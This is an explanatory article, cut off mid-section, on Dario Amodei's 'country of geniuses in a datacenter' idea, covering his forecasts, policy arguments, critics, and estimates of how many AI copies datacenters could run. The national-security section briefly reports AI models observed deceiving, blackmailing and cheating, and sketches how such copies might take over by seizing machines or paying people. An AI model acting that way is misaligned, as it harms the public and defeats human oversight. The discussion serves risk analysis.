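# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the idea of millions of expert-level AI copies working in parallel

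## The phrase and the claims it makes

Dario Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe the artificial intelligence he expects to exist within a few years. It would be one AI model, more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of simultaneous copies that work much faster than people do. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has a doctorate in biophysics and led research at OpenAI, which he and his sister Daniela left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a commentary on the legal-technology blog e-Discovery Team.

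The phrase dates from October 2024, when Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words, on his own website. He wanted to describe what the world might look like if AI goes well. Until then he had talked mostly about the dangers, and people had started to take him for a pessimist. He picked five areas (biology and health, neuroscience, economic development, peace and governance, work and meaning) and asked how far each might get in the five to ten years after sufficiently capable AI arrives. He set aside the question of when it would arrive, but he had to define it to say when the five to ten years begin. He calls it "powerful AI" because he finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and weighed down with science fiction.

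### The definition

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the numbers until the output improves. Running the finished model to get output is called inference. The model processes and produces text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Because the weights are only data, a company can load the same weights onto many machines and run many separate sessions at once. Each session is called an instance, or copy. An agent is an instance that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

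Amodei gives powerful AI six properties:

1. In "pure intelligence", by which he means general problem-solving ability, the model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, from text, sound and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all of it better than the most capable humans.
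3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computing resources that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or other people's software, may slow it down.
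6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together, in the way people collaborate, perhaps after extra training has made some groups of them specialists.

The first four items describe a single worker, and the last two describe a population of such workers. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which can run many copies of the model once training ends. Human experts, by contrast, each take decades to educate and cannot be duplicated.

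The comparison with a good employee is disputed, because people improve at a job over months and the six properties don't include that ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection in February 2026, in his interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he still hires people for simple text work, although models do it at perhaps seven out of ten, because he can't coach a model to do better. Amodei replied that a model can already take in about a million tokens in one session, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this, together with the breadth of its training, may be enough. He saw a good chance that developers would solve learning on the job within a year or two, and thought most of the economic value would come even if they did not.

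### Five claims

The definition, with the forecast that Amodei attaches to it, makes five claims that evidence can support or undermine separately.

1. There will be millions of copies. This is a claim about hardware. In 2024 Amodei rested it on the size of the chip clusters that he expected companies to have by about 2027.
2. Each copy runs 10 to 100 times faster than a person. His basis is the speed of the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Someone who reads 250 words a minute and types 40 needs two minutes to read a 500-word page and over twelve to write one, so the machine's lead is around sixtyfold and fortyfold. He adds that bigger models run slower and better chips run faster, and that the two had so far roughly cancelled out. The comparison is with reading and writing only. Much of a scientist's working day is neither.
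3. Each copy exceeds a Nobel laureate in most fields. The second property sets an even higher bar, since it has the model beating the best humans at everything one can do through a computer.
4. Copies can work together as people do. In the definition this gets one sentence and no supporting argument.
5. The result transforms science within years. For biology and medicine Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He rejects the idea that everything would change in days, because experiments, data, human institutions and physical law all limit what intelligence can do, and he rejects just as firmly the idea that it would add very little.

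The claims about number, speed, quality and joint work are part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, so a system that failed one of them would not qualify. The claim about science is a prediction of what such a system would achieve, and it could turn out false even if somebody built one. A weaker system might also deliver a good part of the benefit. For example, ten million copies that cannot cooperate may be enough for problems that split into independent pieces. Unlike the list of properties, the word "country" implies that the whole population of copies, rather than a single model, should be compared with humanity, and people dispute whether that is the right comparison.

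### The dates and the numbers

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks, and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly a good deal further. He saw a decent chance that it would arrive in that time and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. He based this mainly on the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He also cited a feedback loop, in which AI already wrote much of the code at Anthropic and, in another one to two years, a generation of models might build the next one on its own.

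Amodei gave his most precise odds in the February interview with Patel, where he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He assigned about 5% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another 5% to his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify. Later in the interview he changed the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%", so the numbers are better read as a sign of how confident he felt than as the result of a calculation. He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take one to two years, or "maybe more like one to three".

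His examples of hard-to-verify tasks were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing technique), and writing a novel. The 2024 definition includes writing good novels, and his whole forecast for biology depends on discoveries like CRISPR. So the small doubt he admits is about the claim of quality, in the kind of work that the claim about science most depends on. He still said he was almost sure of getting there, because models already transfer skills from tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot.

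He also remembered his first forecast as firmer than it was. In the interview he recalled saying that powerful AI would come in 2026, maybe 2027, but the essay had given 2026 only as the earliest date. He was categorical that the country of geniuses did not exist in February 2026, because if it did, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for only another year or two, which means until mid-2027 to mid-2028. Over twenty months, the earliest date in his forecast moved from 2026 to 2027. Although a forecast that keeps moving later deserves some suspicion, a one-year slip is within the margin he allowed himself, and the new window is short enough to check.

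Amodei has increased the size of the country more than he has pushed back its expected date. The 2024 essay describes millions of copies. In January 2026 he described 50 million geniuses arriving around 2027, and in June he described 100 million. He presents both later figures as things to imagine, not as calculations. He also raised the standard of genius, from smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields to much more capable than "any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist".

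Speed is the least settled of the numbers. The definition, which Amodei reprinted in January 2026, puts it at 10 to 100 times human speed. A few paragraphs later, he writes in a single sentence that AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Perhaps the hundreds are raw processing speed and the ten is the speed after time spent waiting for the rest of the world, but he does not explain. If work divided perfectly, 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed would do the work of 500 million people. At two hundred times, they would do the work of 10 billion, more than the world's population.

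### The national security adviser

The figure of 50 million geniuses comes from a thought experiment in which Amodei asks readers to imagine themselves as the national security adviser of a major state, assessing a literal country of these geniuses that has appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks the adviser would have five worries. The first is what the country wants, and whether, if hostile, it could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. The second is that even if it has no aims of its own and follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries, terrorists could use some of its people to cause destruction on a far greater scale. The third is that a dictator or rogue company that built and controls it could seize power over everyone else. The fourth is that even if it trades peacefully, it could be so productive that it causes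 mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. The fifth is that the rapid change that follows could indirectly destabilise the world.

He concludes that a competent official would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". Fortune (2026) built its report around that line, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as an attempt to jolt governments and the public into debate.

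The thought experiment leaves out the technology, so someone with no opinion about language models can still judge what 50 million hostile or hireable geniuses would mean. The adviser takes the geniuses' existence, number, speed and ability as given, so the exercise can show how serious the consequences would be, but it is not evidence for the forecast. Amodei grants that the analogy is also imperfect because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

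The first of the five worries, about hostile aims, has a further difficulty. He writes that the country would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but a country can choose because it has a government. Copies that serve thousands of separate customers cannot make a common decision unless they can coordinate on a large scale. This worry therefore depends on the claim about joint work much more than the worry about a dictator does, because a dictator would supply the common purpose. One reply is that copies with identical weights could go wrong in the same way at the same time without communicating.

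Amodei calls such a revolt a real risk, though he does not think it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. His reasons are that AI models already behave unpredictably and that the process that produces them is more like growing something than building it. The behaviours he lists that researchers have seen include deception, blackmail and cheating. He answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by saying that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics, or pay people.

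The idea bears most directly on policy in the debate over chips. The copies run on chips, so limiting a state's chip supply limits how many geniuses it can run. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party, and suggests that this may be the most important single measure available. He says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period will probably fall within those years. After a few years he expects the policy to become less effective, because China will make its own chips. In June Amodei described how a state might use 100 million geniuses for military purposes, with 10 million each working on strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A state three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second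 World War. He proposes that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he backs two bills then before the US Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

Patel asked why China and the United States could not each have a country of geniuses. He pointed out that trade with authoritarian China had made more than a billion people better off, and that the benefits of a new technology have usually been thought worth spreading even under bad governments. Amodei answered that he would sell authoritarian countries products such as cures for diseases, but not the datacenters used to develop them. He expects that once powerful AI exists, growth will come easily and political freedom will be scarce. His reply depends on the country of geniuses being roughly as powerful as he describes. If AI turns out to be an ordinary, useful technology, Patel's argument from the history of trade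 looks much stronger.

### The charge of self-promotion

Anthropic sells access to AI models, and it stands to gain when customers and investors believe that such models will soon amount to a workforce of geniuses. Some critics therefore see the claim as self-serving, as in The New Republic's headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. Similar criticism was already around when Amodei's first essay appeared. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace,'*, a favourable commentary on a legal-technology site, rejects the cynics who call the essay a sales pitch for raising money. Anthropic also has an interest in the export controls that Amodei uses the image to argue for, since they hold back its Chinese competitors along with the Chinese state.

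Amodei had anticipated the objection. He wrote in 2024 that he had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting from the harms, and because it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own interests. He also wanted to avoid grandiosity. He was often put off by AI leaders who talk as if it were their personal mission to bring about the new world, like prophets leading a people to salvation, and he thought it dangerous to describe practical technical goals in religious terms.

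Some people at Anthropic have been less careful than Amodei. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) describes an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that set out a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One slide is weak evidence of what Amodei himself believes. In November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic staff favoured handing decisions to superintelligent AI, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and pointed to hundreds of pages of essays in which he calls for democratic control of AI.

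Those essays do contain things a salesman would leave out. In January 2026 Amodei listed AI companies among the actors who might seize power, and imagined one brainwashing its users. In June he called for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models and for a government power to block their release. He also rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. A sceptic can answer that warnings are also advertising, because a product dangerous enough to alarm a national security adviser must be remarkable.

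Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down in an effort to look like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If talk of danger were mainly a way of raising money, one would expect more of it there. The optimistic half of the vision is more prominent. By Mowshowitz's account, the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

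Amodei's spending is a better guide to his beliefs than his writing. Patel suggested to him that anyone who expected a country of geniuses within three years would buy the biggest datacenter he could get. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but not of how soon revenue would follow, which might take one year, two, or at most five. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), published in Fortune, quotes him as saying that if growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt". He had considered and ruled out buying a trillion dollars of computing a year from the end of 2027, or about five trillion over five years. By October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly 800 billion dollars.

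## Counting the copies a datacenter could run

Amodei gave no arithmetic for his "millions of instances", but the way training works supplies most of it.

### From a training run to a population

Chips do two things with each token during training. In the forward pass they run the model on the text and compute its prediction, exactly as they do when the finished model reads. In the backward pass they work out how each weight should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation. Training on one token therefore costs about as much as reading three. If a company trains on D tokens in T seconds, the same chips can afterwards process about 3D/T tokens a second. Divide that by s, the tokens each copy gets through in a second, and the number of copies is

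N = 3D / (T × s)

Suppose a training run processes 10^14 tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. These are round numbers that describe no real model. The chips can then process about 35 million tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second per copy, close to Amodei's one page in twenty seconds, they could run about 1.2 million copies.

The size of the model doesn't affect the number of copies, because a bigger model takes more computation to train and to run by the same factor. The number depends instead on how much text the company trained on and how quickly. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, calls the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run the model the "training overhang". For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, he found that the training computation could have processed about 900 billion tokens, or some 3,400 years of human thought at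 500 tokens a minute. The overhang grows with the amount of training data, so a company could run more copies of later models, which are trained on more text.

### The sum with 2026 figures

The formula suits GPT-3 better than the models of 2026, because leading developers rarely disclose D and a growing part of training is practice on tasks, in which the model generates much of the text itself. In *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) estimated that ordinary training on text used 60% of OpenAI's training computation in 2024, and expected that share to fall to 5% at the leading company by late 2027. It is easier to estimate the number of copies from the number of chips.

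Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The largest AI datacenter Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and about 1.1 gigawatts of power.

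OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token and that chips running models reach only 5 to 30% of their peak rate. At 300 billion operations per token and 15% of peak, New Carlisle could produce about 690 million tokens a second, enough for 23 million copies at 30 tokens a second each. Combining the least favorable ends of the two ranges gives about 4 million copies, and combining the most favorable ends gives about 140 million.

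So a single site could already run millions of copies in 2026, provided the model is about the size of GPT-5. Dean expected the best models of early 2027 to have the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters (the weights used to produce each token), against 50 to 300 billion in the GPT-5 estimate. New Carlisle could run only about 350,000 copies of a model that big. Nobody knows how large a model has to be to match a Nobel laureate, and the answer could change the number of copies by a factor of nearly seventy.

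### What the sum leaves out

Chips process text more efficiently when a model reads than when it writes. In training, a chip works on all the tokens of a passage at once. When writing, a model must finish each token before starting the next, and for each one the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for everything in the session so far. The chips therefore spend much of their time waiting for memory. Dean assumes that they reach 30 to 40% of their peak speed in training and about 10% when serving customers. That difference alone would cut the illustrative 1.2 million copies to between 300,000 and 400,000.

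Dean also worked out how memory limits the number of copies. He imagined 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and each running his 10-trillion-parameter model. The weights take up 5 terabytes, and a reserve for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for the cache. If the average session is 20,000 tokens long, each chip has room for 440 sessions, or 440,000 in all, running at 45 tokens a second.

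His result depends heavily on the figure of 20,000 tokens per agent. An agent that has worked for hours may have a million tokens of documents, code and notes in its context. By Dean's arithmetic, its cache would be fifty times larger, and the same chips would hold fewer than 9,000 such agents. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, a 2026 benchmark of agent workloads, shows that long sessions already strain the fast memory, so operators move part of the cache to slower memory and disks. They also save computation by reusing stored results, since most of what an agent reads at each step is text it has read before.

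Hidden reasoning further reduces visible output. Current models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each hidden token takes as much computation as a visible one. In 2024, Dean assumed eight hidden tokens for every visible one. At that ratio, the same number of copies can run, but only a ninth of their output is visible.

The company also needs its chips for other things. Denain and colleagues put 44% of OpenAI's chips on running models in 2025 and the rest on training and experiments. Copies that serve paying customers are included in the 44%, and the company cannot reassign them to a cancer project without losing the revenue. Dean's projection for the leading company in late 2027 is more drastic:

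| Use of the company's chips, late 2027 | Share |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring | 4% |

Dean allots only 6% of the computing to the geniuses, because he thinks that more AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Six per cent of the 23 million copies New Carlisle could run is 1.4 million.

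### How fast is one copy?

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times rests partly on a comparison with human typing, which is slow, and the model's advantage is smaller in other comparisons. Steinhardt collected several human speeds from the psychological literature: about 160 words a minute for speaking, 300 for reading and 380 for thinking. Amodei's model writes 1,500 words a minute, which is more than nine times the speed of speech but only about four times the speed of thought. People also think in flashes of words rather than whole sentences, and a study that Steinhardt cites estimates the speed of thought at about 4,200 words a minute once the flashes are expanded into sentences, which is faster than the model.

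Thinking speed seems the fairest comparison for a scientist's work, because a model thinks by writing tokens. If a model writes eight hidden tokens for each visible one, Amodei's page takes about three minutes instead of twenty seconds, while a typist needs over twelve minutes. But a person writing a careful page of argument also pauses along the way. Steinhardt notes that models often write things people produce slowly, such as code or passages with references, but that they are also wordy, so each word conveys less. Four times human speed is a reasonable estimate for 2024 models, and the higher end of Amodei's range holds only for particular tasks, above all reading.

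The speed of a given model also changes with how its owner runs it. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute, about the speed of human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 at 1,200. GPT-4 had sped up to about 540 by the time he published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* in June. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy later reported that one version of GPT-4 had slowed from around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release to 1,200.

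Owners can run fewer copies at higher speed, because a chip that works on fewer sessions at once finishes each token sooner, and spreading one copy over more chips speeds it up further. In Dean's example, the 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy thirty times faster but cuts total output about fifteenfold.

Steinhardt's rule is gentler. Making each copy k² times faster cuts total output by a factor of k, which leaves 1/k³ as many copies. With k = 5, a model that runs at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, with 1/125 as many copies. Steinhardt seems to have misapplied his own rule when he writes that the computing power behind 1.8 million years of work could instead have 360,000 agents each do a year's work in three days. By his rule, only 14,400 agents could run at that speed. They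 would need 25 batches to do 360,000 years of work, which would take 2.4 months, as long as the original 1.8 million years.

Under this rule, New Carlisle could run about 5 million copies at ten times the speed of human thought, or about 160,000 at a hundred times. One very large site could therefore meet the lower end of Amodei's definition in 2026 with a model of GPT-5's size. Running millions of copies at a hundred times human speed would take dozens of such sites.

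### From tokens to workers

Converting a token count into an amount of work is the weakest step in every estimate of this kind. Denain and colleagues did it in two ways for GPT-5, which they estimated was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. They first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, which gave 80 million workers. They then used software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, which gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

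The common alternative is to divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain, often taken as 10^15 operations a second. Denain and colleagues calculated that this would give OpenAI about 100,000 workers, 800 times fewer than their first method. The gap shows how little anyone knows about converting computing power into human labor. The conversion also varies by task. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job, but it may need many times more than a person for software work.

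Milkweed's *Compute as People* instead used the prices of AI services and chips to estimate that half an hour on one H100 is worth about an hour of expert labour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 44% of them worked around the clock at Milkweed's rate, they would match 6.4 million people on 40-hour weeks. This is close to the 7 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Milkweed's estimate also rests on how models perform on software and research-engineering tasks. The world's whole stock is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and running all of it around the clock at the same rate would match about 126 million people. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) considers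 agents that work a full week without waiting for instructions, and concludes that their number is probably much lower than people expect but growing much faster.

All these figures apply only to tasks that the models can already do. If a model fails at a task however long it runs, adding copies does not help, and the exchange rate between copies and human workers is undefined. Steinhardt therefore preferred to call his future system a "sped-up worker" with an odd profile of skills, and warned against picturing a sped-up human. Denain and colleagues give the same caveat for their figure of 7 million workers. That figure is roughly the number of people needed to do the same tasks, which in 2025 were a small part of what 7 million people do. Copies working on a shared project also get in one another's way, so each extra copy adds less.

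### Earlier counts

Before Amodei wrote his essay, others had estimated how many AI copies could run. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in 2022 in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", a post on his blog Cold Takes, to argue that AI no smarter than people could still overpower them by numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one in 2024 in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, to argue that AI would soon speed up its own development.

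| Estimate | Year it describes | Computing power assumed | What counts as one person or copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | about 2036 | as much as a training run of 10^30 operations | 10^14 operations a second | several hundred million copies for a year |
| Steinhardt | 2030 | as much as a training run of 10^28 operations | 500 tokens a minute | 1.8 million years of work (0.4 to 10 million) |
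| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | tens of millions of A100 chips, half kept for experiments | 100 tokens a minute | 100 million human-equivalents |
| Dean | late 2027 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 6% of one company's total | a copy running at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 copies, each about 50 times as fast as human thought |
| Denain and colleagues | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 500 tokens a minute, or 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of work | 7 million workers |

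The estimates differ mostly because of the assumptions in the middle columns. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at a fifth of the speed Steinhardt does, which makes his population five times larger. Dean's 600,000 copies each run at fifty times the speed of human thought, so together they produce as many tokens as 30 million people. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions depends on a training run about 2,000 times larger than the largest one known, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 operations.

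Aschenbrenner's method was the crudest. He took the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, three cents per thousand tokens, and the cost of an hour on an A100, about a dollar, and concluded that each chip could produce 33,000 tokens an hour. Tens of millions of chips would then produce about a trillion tokens an hour, equivalent to 200 million people thinking, and he halved that to leave chips for experiments. A price includes the seller's profit, so the chips could probably produce more tokens than he estimated. He also assumed that better models would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo.

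Steinhardt's forecast already looks too low. If Grok 4 is about the size of GPT-5, its training computation would be enough for about 6 million years of human-speed thinking, more than three times what he expected in 2030. He assumed that models would grow much larger as training runs did, and his numbers imply about 20 trillion operations per token, about seventy times the midpoint of the estimate for GPT-5. Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. He expected OpenAI to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's total grew from about 380,000 to 1.74 million over that year.

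### Power and chip supply

The chips needed to run that many copies are hard to get. Dean found that the bottlenecks in making them are the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory and the fast memory. He expected both to expand by about 1.65 times a year after allowing for harder manufacturing. Better chip designs add another factor of 1.35, so the world's stock grows about 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* lists the same two constraints. Supply has kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

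According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity also grew 4.6-fold, the number of AI workers it could run would have risen from 7 million in autumn 2025 to about 32 million by autumn 2026.

Shortages of electricity and construction labour may limit datacenters sooner than a shortage of chips. Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, told G20 countries in September 2026 that building datacenters was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", and that power and construction labour were in huge shortage (IANS, *Build data centres to win AI race*, 2026). Anthropic wants permits, so he had a reason to stress the point, but its rivals describe the same scarcity. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI said its capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025 and that it planned 30 by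 2030. The memo, described in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later, though OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small.

They can still be used to test Amodei's larger figures. At New Carlisle's efficiency, 50 million copies of a GPT-5-sized model running at ten times the speed of human thought would need about 11 gigawatts, and 100 million would need 22. The chips that Dean expected for 2027 need about a third as much power for the same computation, which would lower the totals to roughly 4 and 8 gigawatts. With those chips, the 50 million geniuses Amodei imagines for about 2027 would take around half of Anthropic's projected capacity at the end of that year. Running 100 million would take all of it, leaving nothing for training, experiments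 or customers.

If a genius requires a 10-trillion-parameter model, 50 million of them would need more than 250 gigawatts. All the world's AI chips together drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). The gap might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and at that rate a seventyfold difference would close in under two years. But part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't reduce power use. Developers have also tended to use such gains for better models, so the first geniuses would probably be few and expensive, with millions coming later.

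## Theory of parallel work: how far more workers speed a project

A datacenter may be able to run millions of copies of a model, but a million workers do not finish a project a million times sooner. Some steps have to wait for others, and workers repeat each other's work and spend time keeping one another informed. Computer scientists, economists and software managers have studied these losses separately, and their formulas give very different limits on what a large workforce can do.

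### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the simplest argument in 1967. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a project. A share p of the work divides cleanly among any number of workers, and the remaining 1 − p consists of steps that must follow one another. N workers finish the divisible part in p/N, but the sequential part still takes 1 − p. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

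S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As the number of workers N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the project that can be divided. If 95% of a project is divisible, a million copies finish it about 20 times faster, and if 99% is divisible, about 100 times faster. In the 95% case, the first 19 workers give a tenfold speedup, and the other 999,981 only double it.

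Faster copies can shorten sequential steps that consist of thinking, which extra copies cannot do. Thinking is sometimes the slow part, as in *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents run machine-learning experiments. Two graphics chips made each experiment only 1.52 times faster, and four made it only 2.18 times faster, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. By Amdahl's formula, about 70% of the time could be divided among chips, so no number of chips would make those experiments more than three or four times faster.

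*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of people working with AI agents, compares Amdahl's limit with a counterpoint John Gustafson published in 1988. Amdahl considered how quickly N workers could finish a fixed problem, while Gustafson considered how much they could do in a fixed time. If a million copies spend 95% of their time on divisible work, they do about 950,000 times as much as one copy would in the same period. A country of geniuses might therefore speed up the cure for one cancer by a modest factor while also working on thousands of other diseases.

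Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup because it assumes that dividing the work adds no overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for what agents lose by coordinating in natural language. It replaces the number of workers, N, with N × E, where E is an efficiency term between 0 and 1. If E stays constant, the maximum speedup is unchanged, but a team needs more copies to approach it. If E falls in inverse proportion to team size, N × E stops growing and extra workers add no speed. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams gained less speed than Amdahl's law allows, even on highly divisible tasks that the researchers had divided among the agents in advance.

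### The parallelization exponent

Amdahl's formula needs a list of steps, and nobody has such a list for a whole field of research. Economists who study growth use a cruder equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort going into it and θ is a constant. The exponent β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented this effect in computer chips, where doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The parallelization exponent λ instead describes how much a field gains by adding researchers at the same time.

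If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that it usually won't, because researchers can duplicate each other's work. A second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory that makes the same robots doubles the supply. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

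A researcher who works ten times faster doesn't have this problem, because she knows what she has already done and each step builds on the last. The usual formula therefore counts speed in full and discounts only numbers:

effective research effort = speed × N^λ

If λ = 0.5, N parallel workers count as the square root of N. A million copies at ten times human speed then count as 10 × 1,000, or 10,000 researchers. Ten million copies at human speed count as only about 3,200, although both groups produce the same number of tokens.

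The owner of a datacenter has to choose between more copies and faster ones. By Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, the New Carlisle site could run about 5 million copies at ten times the speed of human thought or 160,000 at a hundred times. With λ at 0.5, the 5 million count as about 22,000 researchers and the 160,000 count as 40,000, even though the smaller group produces only a third as many tokens. The larger group is more productive only if λ is above two-thirds. An owner who believes λ is low should therefore run fewer, faster copies, and the country of geniuses might then have well under a million of them.

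The formula puts no ceiling on effort, because at λ = 0.5 quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the effort, however many there are already. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that useful effort at any moment cannot exceed what the available "parallelization technology" can absorb. This technology is whatever helps people divide research, run the parts side by side and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, or a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a production line at once.

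Human research populations grew slowly, so Trammell thinks this ceiling rarely mattered in the past. It could matter a great deal once AI systems do AI research and each improvement adds more researchers. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research effort, progress keeps accelerating, as the standard models predict. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

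### Estimates of the exponent

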